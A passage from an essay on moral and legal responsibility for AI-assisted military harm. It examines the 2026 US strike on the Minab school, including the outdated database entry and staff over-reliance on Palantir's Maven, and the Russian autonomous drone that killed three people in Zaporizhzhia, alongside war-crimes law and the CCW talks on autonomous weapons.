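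The proof also leaves out the firm, because it excludes everyone outside the loop on the ground that they had no effect on the outcome. But the directors who connected the programs and could have switched them off plainly affected it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an idea they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia relied on a very similar idea when it ordered an airline to pay for a chatbot's mistake without asking which employee had made it.

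## The strike on the Minab school

A tribunal could make Air Canada pay because it had power over the airline, but few courts have that kind of power over a government at war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern town of about 80,000 people. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

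According to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), 156 people died: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts range from just over 150 to at least 175. The missiles were almost certainly American. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that munitions experts thought the fragments matched a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to use. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to Congress. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

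People approved the target, so this case does not raise Sparrow's worry about a machine making a choice for which nobody is responsible. But software helped prepare the target list, and officials blame part of the failure on staff who trusted it too much.

Most of what the public knows about the planning comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* carries their account, which describes many small mistakes and no single catastrophic one. That description may well be true, but it makes it easier to blame nobody in particular, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

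### An old entry and a stray note

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, workers fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Human Rights Watch found that the wall went up between February and September 2016, its crisis advocacy director reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

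The American military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Centcom reportedly took their coordinates from this entry without checking it against recent images. Newspapers learned this from a preliminary inquiry that the government has not published, but commercially available satellite images show that the entry was about ten years out of date.

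According to the unnamed officials, one analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database behind the target lists. The analyst may have noticed building work without recognising a school, and so may not have realised how much the note mattered. The officer who drew up the coordinates could truthfully say that she had never seen the note. That may excuse her, but it does not excuse whoever ran two intelligence systems that did not share information.

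Military lawyers also review American targets. Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the same outdated entry would not have found the mistake, because a naval base is a lawful target. Anyone who managed this process had reason to expect such errors. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

### One target every 86 seconds

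In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average.

The 86 seconds was the pace of the attacks, not the time anyone spent on each target. Forces can strike many places at once, and before the war began, planners had put the Minab site on the target list for the first day. Targets on that list pass through what the military calls the kill chain, a series of stages that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The 86 seconds would limit the review only if one person had to approve every strike as it happened.

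The time available for each target depends on how many people review the list and how many days they have, neither of which is public. Suppose a quick look at a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, a proper study takes two hours, and reviewers work ten hours a day.

| Check on each of 1,000 targets | Total work | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 167 hours | 17 days | Under 2 days |
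| Two hours | 2,000 hours | 200 days | 20 days |

I invented these times, and a real check involves more than one image. Still, they suggest that a pace of 86 seconds did not rule out a quick look at every site. A small team would have needed a couple of days and could have started months earlier, because the sites were fixed.

The officials say that the order for a huge assault left less time to finalise targets. On the first day of this war the attackers set the date and the number of targets themselves, whereas Sparrow expected the speed of combat to push people out of decisions. The planners were like the caseworker with 200 files, in that someone above them had decided how much they had to do and by when.

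### What staff expected of Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose targets and coordinate attacks. The Minab site was entered into Maven with the wrong label and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Preparing such a list includes judging how each target serves the aims of the operation, and in earlier wars it took staff hours. People involved in the investigation say that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

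Judging how useful a site would be as a target does not establish that it is still a naval base. Staff could have used the hours that Maven saved to check the entries. Instead, the officials say, some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why they did. This looks like automation bias, since they seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was sound.

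Early reports quoted officials who thought it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error. That is compatible with the later account, in which people made the entry and failed to update it, and software that was never meant to catch the mistake did not. Just Security raises the concern that such a tool can make an old error look like the result of careful analysis.

The same mistake could have happened with paper files, as Belgrade shows. But a planner with a paper file would have known that only a person would check it.

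### The team that was not asked

The Pentagon used to employ more people to look for mistakes of this kind. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the teams that work on civilian harm. They map the civilians around a target, estimate their likely number, and develop less dangerous ways to attack. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge of the cuts. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

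Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to exclude the team from planning. Reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the building. On my invented figures, the one person left would have needed 17 working days to spend ten minutes on each target.

Hegseth's position resembles that of the Uber managers who took the second operator out of the test cars. He may never have heard of Minab, but he removed people whose job was to notice civilians. Kumar writes that retired military leaders had publicly warned about the planned cuts in July 2025. Hegseth can reply that the remaining lawyers and intelligence officers should have been enough.

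Someone may also have had a chance to stop after the first missile. The officials counted two missiles, while Just Security counts three. It reports that after the first one the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room. Anyone who launched the later missiles separately might have been able to see what the first had hit, but nobody had an opportunity to reconsider if officers had programmed them all beforehand. The government has not said how the missiles were launched.

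| What went wrong | Where the account comes from | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as part of a base | Press reports of the preliminary inquiry; satellite images show that the entry was old | The DIA; the Centcom officers who used the entry |
| The 2019 note never reached the main database | Unnamed officials | Whoever ran the two systems |
| Planners had too little time | Unnamed officials | The administration and senior commanders |
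| Staff expected Maven to find old data | Unnamed officials | Centcom; perhaps Palantir |
| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Unnamed officials | Hegseth; the planners who left the team out |

### "A human decided"

Central Command says that humans made the decisions. NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) describes a talk in which a former CIA director also said he believed that a person had decided, with help from AI. NDTV presents this as a rejection of the reports about excessive reliance on AI, but a person can make a decision and still rely far too much on software in making it.

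If Centcom is right that humans decided, it cannot blame the machine for the strike. But it has not said publicly which humans decided or what they had checked.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agree that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They add that military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises. Palantir has staff with security clearances inside Centcom's headquarters. Their job is to keep the software running, but their presence gave the company some opportunity to find out what users expected. The EU's AI Act would require a provider to help users avoid relying on a system too much, but it does not cover military systems.

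After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The feature shows that a check of this kind was technically possible, and that either Palantir or the Pentagon could have asked for one earlier. It does not prove that Palantir was careless before. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, since companies would otherwise be afraid to make repairs.

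Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a stake in the claim that a human decided, because the military reportedly used Claude through Maven. Just before the war, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the military's use of Claude stayed within the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

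Anthropic's rule that a human must decide is reasonable as a statement about autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify how much that person has to know. An officer who approves a target in ten seconds based on a ten-year-old entry still satisfies it. Anthropic did not offer the rule as a protection against bad data, and the officials complained about reliance on Maven, not about any particular model.

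### An investigation without a published result

Centcom's investigation began in March. According to Kumar, it is a fact-finding inquiry under army rules, led by a general outside the chain of command of the people involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The unnamed officials say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and that by September the report had been nearly complete for several months.

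President Trump at first suggested that Iran had carried out the strike. On 14 July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever establish the facts, according to the Los Angeles Times. Members of Congress had demanded the investigation's findings the day before (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Senators had already added a clause to a draft defense bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until his department released information about the strike (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*).

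The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing and that there was nothing to announce. The House version of the defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but an official could avoid that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

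The elections took place on 3 November. On 27 November ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not published its conclusions. As far as is publicly known, it has not disciplined anyone.

A court in Tehran held the first hearing that week in families' civil case for compensation from the United States. Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed this claim from Iranian state television in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), but no independent source has confirmed it. States are usually immune from damages claims in one another's courts, so even a family that won in Tehran would struggle to collect any money.

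### What the United States owes as a state

Under the international law of state responsibility, the conduct of soldiers counts as the conduct of their state. If they break the laws of war, the state must make full reparation, including compensation and help with recovery, and must investigate and prosecute any war crimes. A claimant does not have to prove that a particular officer was guilty, much as Moffatt did not have to find a careless employee at the airline.

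The most relevant rule is the duty of precaution, which requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty comes from a treaty that the United States has not joined, but the US government accepts the general rule as customary law, which binds every state. Just Security considers the strike hard to reconcile with this duty because the site was fixed, nothing stopped the Americans from looking at it, and unclassified images showed that it had changed.

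The government could argue from the American military manual, which requires soldiers to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets in good faith, on the information available to them at the time. An officer who sees only the DIA's entry can meet that standard. But the analyst's note was available to the American military in 2019, and to anyone there who could open the other system. If "available" means available to the officer, a government can weaken its duty by keeping its records in separate systems. I think the better reading for state responsibility is that a state must answer for what its agencies knew, even if the officer is excused.

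The United States has often avoided admitting fault. Kumar describes payments to families made without any admission of wrongdoing. After American forces hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, President Obama apologised by telephone, and the military imposed only minor discipline. The military argued that people normally reserve the term "war crimes" for intentional acts.

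### Negligent or reckless

A war crime requires a guilty person as well as a breach of the rules. A negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, while a reckless person knows about the risk and takes it without good reason. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Kumar argues that a reckless attack can be a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its study of customary law that war crimes must be wilful, and that reckless acts count as wilful. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town knowing there is a high and unjustified risk of killing civilians, but not wanting to kill them. In American military law, however, "willfully" generally means deliberately, and the Pentagon's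 manual says that a mistaken attack is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions.

Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), under which crimes generally require intent and knowledge. It concludes that an attack based on an old database entry falls well short of intentionally attacking a school. Much of the disagreement between the two articles is therefore about which law to apply, though Kumar also gives more weight to the cuts Hegseth had made.

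Even Kumar's standard requires somebody to have known about the risk. The officer who drew up the coordinates seems at worst negligent if she believed the building was a barracks. The people above her are harder to excuse. Suppose one entry in a thousand describes a place that civilians have since taken over. An officer who prepares one target has a 0.1% chance of sending a missile to such a place. A commander who approves 1,000 targets without checking how old the entries are has a 63% chance of hitting at least one. He knows less than the officer about any single building, but he has much more reason to expect that one of the strikes will hit the wrong building.

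That alone does not make him reckless, because commanders in every war can expect some mistakes. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level would excuse errors that remain after reasonable care. Whether the risk was justified depends on how easily he could have reduced it, and a recent photograph would have shown a sports field. He could still defend himself by showing that he reasonably believed others had checked. The investigators' interviews would help a court decide whether he reasonably believed this.

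The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a firmer conclusion in September. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd, where a strike on the same day killed 22 people. It said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the mission's report is not binding.

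According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither remark addresses whether anyone had checked the target.

### What a commander answers for

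Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that he did not order if he knew or had reason to know about them and did not prevent or punish them. Just Security doubts that the doctrine applies here because it says the Rome Statute requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously ignored clear information about it. But that is the statute's test for civilian superiors, such as a defense secretary. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known, which is easier to prove.

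A more basic difficulty in this case is that the doctrine makes a commander responsible only for crimes his subordinates committed. If ten people each made a small mistake and none of them was reckless, the commander is not guilty under this doctrine, however badly he ran the headquarters. He could still be guilty directly if he recklessly approved the target himself. A court would also need jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, though Iran could accept its authority for this war.

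A more modest charge under American military law is dereliction of duty. A prosecutor has to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or deliberately failed to carry it out. Just Security considers this the most realistic route because it does not require intent to hit a school. But the charge covers only people in uniform, so it cannot be used against Hegseth or anyone at Palantir. The prosecutor also needs a specific person with a specific duty, and there may be no such person if no regulation assigned the task of checking the age of an entry.

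Prosecutors may then turn to whoever left the clearest trace. In Minab that could be the analyst who wrote the 2019 note, who seems to have paid more attention than anyone else. Iran's embassy in South Africa has instead publicly named two officers of the warship that it says fired the missiles, called them criminals and threatened to find them. A launch crew usually receives its coordinates from others and has little means of checking what is there. If that was the case here, these officers had far less influence over the mistake than the people who planned the attack, and a foreign government is making them into a moral crumple zone.

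### A gap or a refusal?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between culpability and accountability helps here, because Minab looks different depending on which of them is missing.

People in the American government can explain much of what happened. They know who entered the target and who approved it, they have interviewed those involved, and according to the officials they finished most of the work months ago. Zarei, whose son Alí died at the school, told the news agency EFE that he wanted to know how a country with the best satellites had attacked it, and why. Sparrow thought relatives were owed this kind of answer. The government could give it without anyone building a more transparent machine. It has withheld the answer, which I would call a refusal rather than a responsibility gap.

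The government may have good reasons for secrecy. A report on targeting could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence, and publishing names could put people in danger, as the threats against the two officers show. But officials could remove names and methods and still acknowledge that American missiles hit the school and explain why. They could also give Congress a classified version. Mark Esper, who was defense secretary in Trump's first term, says the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

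It is harder to say whether there is a gap in blame. Many of the people involved may have made only minor mistakes, such as trusting an entry, trusting the officer who had trusted it, or assuming that Maven would notice an error. Together, these mistakes may seem too small to match the deaths of 120 children. Da Silva would call that mismatch a gap, and it could remain even if the Pentagon published everything.

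But this reasoning covers only the people who handled the target. The decisions to attack 1,000 sites on the first day, to leave two databases unconnected and to cut the civilian-harm team from ten to one were significant, and the people who made them had time to think. Philosophers who argue that responsibility gaps exist usually point to a machine whose behavior nobody could predict. Here, people mainly needed to predict that a building's use might change in ten years. If the report shows that every officer followed the rules and that no rule required anyone to look at a recent picture, most of the blame will belong to whoever wrote those rules and whoever decided that the attack could not wait for a better check.

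## The Zaporizhzhia drone and the talks on a weapons treaty

People chose the Minab school as a target, though they checked it badly. In Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, Russian operators seem to have left the final choice of target to a computer. On 6 July 2026 they launched a small fixed-wing drone towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. On the way it flew into the wall of a block of flats, where people had taken shelter, and blew up. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

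Most of what the public knows about the drone comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, Ukrainian investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was meant to find a target. The drone navigated by comparing the view from its camera with stored pictures of the terrain. The software was trained to recognise certain kinds of object, and the investigators think it was looking for propane tanks.

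Both armies had for two years used a more limited form of machine vision, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds a target on a video link and marks it, and software steers the drone through the last seconds even if jamming cuts the link. In Zaporizhzhia, nobody marked a target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that an army would want to go further because a drone without a control link has no such link to jam and doesn't give away its operator's location.

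### How investigators worked this out

The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together on 6 July, and none transmitted a radio signal. This doesn't prove that AI guided them. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a fixed route to a fixed point.

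The better evidence is the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that students and robotics firms use and that sells for as little as $249. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian specialists said they could read the stored terrain pictures and the code listing the kinds of object the software would attack.

Ukraine is a party to the war, and its officials supplied both the wreckage and the interpretation of the code. The reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its products. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. UA.News says Reuters could not independently verify the reports. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* reports that senior UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment when journalists asked about the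 attack.

It is fairly well established that Russia was flying drones of this kind over the city, but less certain that this one picked a target. The drone hit the wall before reaching the petrol station, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether its software had recognised a tank by then.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, believes that, if the findings are right, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone that chose its own target. Such drones had probably killed soldiers before. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' Ukrainian manufacturer said that AI had identified the targets.

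### What people decided and what the computer decided

The operators took no part in decisions once the drone was in the air, but people had made most of the decisions before then. Russia has not described these decisions, so the last two columns of the table are inferences.

| Decision | Who or what made it | Who could have prevented it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a petrol station in a city | Russian commanders | The commanders | Civilians were likely to be nearby |
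| Use an experimental drone with no radio link | Russian commanders | The commanders | Nobody could call it off |
| Teach the software to look for propane tanks | The developers | The developers and whoever hired them | How often it failed in tests, if they ran any |
| Pick one object at the station | The onboard computer | Nobody, after launch | The kind of object, but not which one |
| Steer past the building | The onboard computer | Nobody, after launch | Some drones would miss |

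The commanders had the kind of control that Himmelreich describes, since the three people would have lived if the drone had stayed on the ground. The commanders could not have predicted that it would hit that wall, but anyone who sends an explosive into a residential district, aimed at a place that stores fuel, can expect to kill somebody. They easily meet the knowledge condition under the looser standard of foresight that makes the bank's manager responsible for a refused loan.

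The computer's choice of target may have had nothing to do with the deaths. As far as anyone knows, it never selected a person. It failed to steer round a building. That makes the case closer to Sparrow's stray shell, for which the person who fired it is responsible, than to his bomber. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

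The case would be harder if the steering had worked but the recognition had failed. Suppose the drone had flown past the petrol station and hit a row of oxygen cylinders behind a clinic because they looked like propane tanks. Nobody would have chosen to hit the clinic, but the developers would have known, or could have found out, how often the software confused the two, and the commanders could have asked. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, the commanders had two months to collect results, and they would have no excuse whether or not they did.

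Nvidia is a weaker candidate for blame. It told the reporters that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers can get it there. A company that makes a cheap general-purpose computer has little control over how it is used after resale, though it may still owe some effort to find out. Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile marked as manufactured in March 2025, after the West had imposed export restrictions, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

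### Did anyone have meaningful control?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control" since about 2013, when the British group Article 36 introduced the phrase. It was popular partly because it was vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system is under meaningful human control if it passes two tests, which they call tracking and tracing.

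Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. If civilians walk into the target area and that is a reason to stop, the system should stop. Somebody who presses a launch button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but if neither he nor the machine can respond to the civilians, nobody has meaningful control. A system could meet this condition with nobody in the loop if it reliably did what the moral reasons required.

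Tracing requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

Both tests come from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man may be too drunk to respond to reasons when he crashes his car, but we can trace the crash to his decision to drink before driving.

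The Zaporizhzhia drone fails the tracking test. The people by the wall were a strong reason to turn away, but on the Ukrainian account the software looked only for things to attack. The drone also missed, so it did badly at what its operators wanted.

The test has a problem, though. If the commanders wanted to burn petrol stations and did not care who died, a drone that hit the tanks and killed the customers would have followed their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they mean moral reasons, and that commanders have a reason to spare civilians whether they accept it or not. But then a pilot who deliberately steers a drone into a crowd lacks meaningful control of it, which is an odd thing to say about a murderer. Since the law already forbids deliberately killing civilians, it may be better for a treaty to ask only whether the weapon could have responded to a decent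 commander's reasons.

The tracing test is easier to pass because somebody decided to try out an experimental weapon on a city, and that person combined the launch crew's knowledge with the developers', or should have. The launch crew may have known the city but not how often the software failed, while the developers knew how often it failed but not where the army would send it, so neither group alone would have understood enough. As with the drunk driver, it does not matter that the person who made the decision could do nothing in the last few seconds.

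Outsiders cannot do the tracing because the published accounts name neither the developers nor the commander. This is a problem of evidence that a government could solve quickly if it wanted to. The drone therefore seems to have lacked meaningful human control without leaving a responsibility gap. The people who launched it are to blame largely because they gave up control of it.

### Can a court find a guilty person?

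Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face trial when a weapon kills unforeseeably and nobody is watching. Some lawyers disagree and think that existing law covers such deaths, because whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does.

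His argument is less convincing here than when a weapon hits something nobody wanted it to hit, because people chose the petrol station. Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime, and a petrol station is a civilian object unless the army is using it or intends to. Prosecutors would have to show that the commanders knew the station was civilian, but not that they wanted to kill Bubynets. UA.News reported that police opened a war crimes case on the day of the attack, seven weeks before The New York Times described the software.

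A trial is also possible in principle. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, and Ukraine joined the court in January 2025. The cases are against commanders accused of directing a campaign against civilian objects, so judges can decide them without knowing which crew fired which missile. Russia rejects the court's authority, so none of the four is likely to appear before it soon.

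Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that loss of contact makes evidence scarce. A recording of the video link may show what the operator saw, but if a drone flies without a link, its stored data may burn with it. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia knew as much as they did because two drones had failed to explode and the computers were not encrypted. Russia can easily encrypt them in future.

### Paying without proof of fault

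Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in a 2016 article that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as destroying a village, although nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal courts could then convict no one. She suggested a separate category of "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which the state would have to pay even if no individual was guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks and ordinary weapons.

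States already owe reparation for unlawful attacks, but a family whose house collapses in a lawful attack has no claim under international law today. War torts in the later, wider form would also make the state pay in such cases because it caused the harm, much as manufacturers do under Europe's product liability rules.

Crootof's scheme suits the evidence in Zaporizhzhia, because investigators are surer that the drone was Russian than that it chose its target. The families would have to prove only that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, and nothing about the software or anyone's intentions.

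One objection is that the scheme puts a price on civilians, which a rich state could treat as a running cost. Crootof replies that war torts would work alongside war crimes law, as civil claims work alongside domestic criminal law, where a killer who pays damages can still go to prison. That answers the objection only if prosecutions happen, and critics could worry that a government that has paid will find it easier to refuse to hand anyone over.

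Another issue is incentives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 strikes by autonomous drones would kill 20 civilians and 1,000 strikes by piloted drones 30.

| Rule | Cost of 1,000 autonomous strikes | Cost of 1,000 piloted strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State pays $100,000 for each death from an autonomous weapon | $2 million | Nothing |
| State pays $100,000 for each civilian death | $2 million | $3 million |

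A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would reward the army for using the weapon that kills more people. Crootof's broader proposal avoids this, but it would cost states much more, and the states that fight most would have the least reason to accept it.

Someone also has to collect the compensation. In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, set up a register in The Hague to record claims for damage from Russia's invasion, without Russia's participation. The families can have their loss recorded there. Compensation would not reveal who sent the drone or satisfy anyone who wants that person punished, so war torts would not narrow Danaher's retribution gap.

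### What the experts agreed

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for 12 years when the drone hit Zaporizhzhia. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to work out what the rules might contain, leaving open whether they would be legally binding.

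The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define autonomous weapons and confirm that the laws of war apply to them. They require human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and describe how people should exercise both. They also contain measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life.

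A March draft had stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. The day before the report was adopted, Armenia's delegate welcomed the latest version for keeping human responsibility and "a responsible human chain of command and control", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

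Other passages disappeared in the final days. An earlier draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. It allowed them to keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports objections that this exception let states keep weapons the law already prohibits. In September the chair dropped the whole paragraph for a different reason. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had.

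According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". The remaining requirement, according to the chair's summary, is that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

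These cuts matter for the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone. A rule about design would cover whether they had tested it, and a rule about traceability would require them to make it possible to reconstruct what the software did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also complains that the report gives no responsibility to the companies that build such systems.

Negotiators kept the requirement of human judgement and control, but states disagree about what it means. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. On that reading, a commander might meet it by choosing the area and the kind of target before launch, which Russia's commanders appear to have done.

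In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argued that the text had to keep human control because without it nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a war crime. The Zaporizhzhia attack suggests that this is too pessimistic, since whoever launched the drone is responsible even though nobody controlled it afterwards. Human control is still worth requiring, mainly because an operator who could see the people by the wall might have spared them.

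### Why states disagree

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said such weapons could considerably reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

Its claim that existing law is enough is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. If the petrol station was civilian, the attack was already illegal under existing law, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have made it more so. But if each state decides what counts as control, Russia can decide that launching the drone was enough control.

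The United States has given similar reasons over the years. In 2018 it argued to the expert group that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and so protect civilians. It also prefers the term "judgement" to "control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgement in deciding to launch a weapon that she will not control afterwards. The directive does require realistic testing, a requirement that a Russian commander may not have faced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

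The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks existing law needs additions. It worries that users of these weapons do not know exactly what the weapons will hit, or when and where, which makes it hard to limit the effects as the law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for two further rules.

One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not be likely to hit civilians, wounded soldiers, or soldiers who were surrendering, as in Sparrow's example. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

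The other would restrict autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Many civilian objects become lawful targets temporarily because of how an army uses them. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A tank's status does not change in this way, so software trained to recognise tanks is less likely to attack something that has regained legal protection. This rule appeared in earlier drafts but was no longer in the version the experts considered in August.

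The ICRC's rule is also the one that would have mattered most in Zaporizhzhia. Under existing law, a prosecutor must prove whether the Russian army had reason to think that Ukrainian troops were using the petrol station. Under the ICRC's rule, a drone whose code listed propane tanks as targets would be illegal to use whether or not troops were there, and investigators could prove the violation by reading the code. The rule would be harder to enforce if the drone had burned or its software could recognise both propane tanks and trucks.

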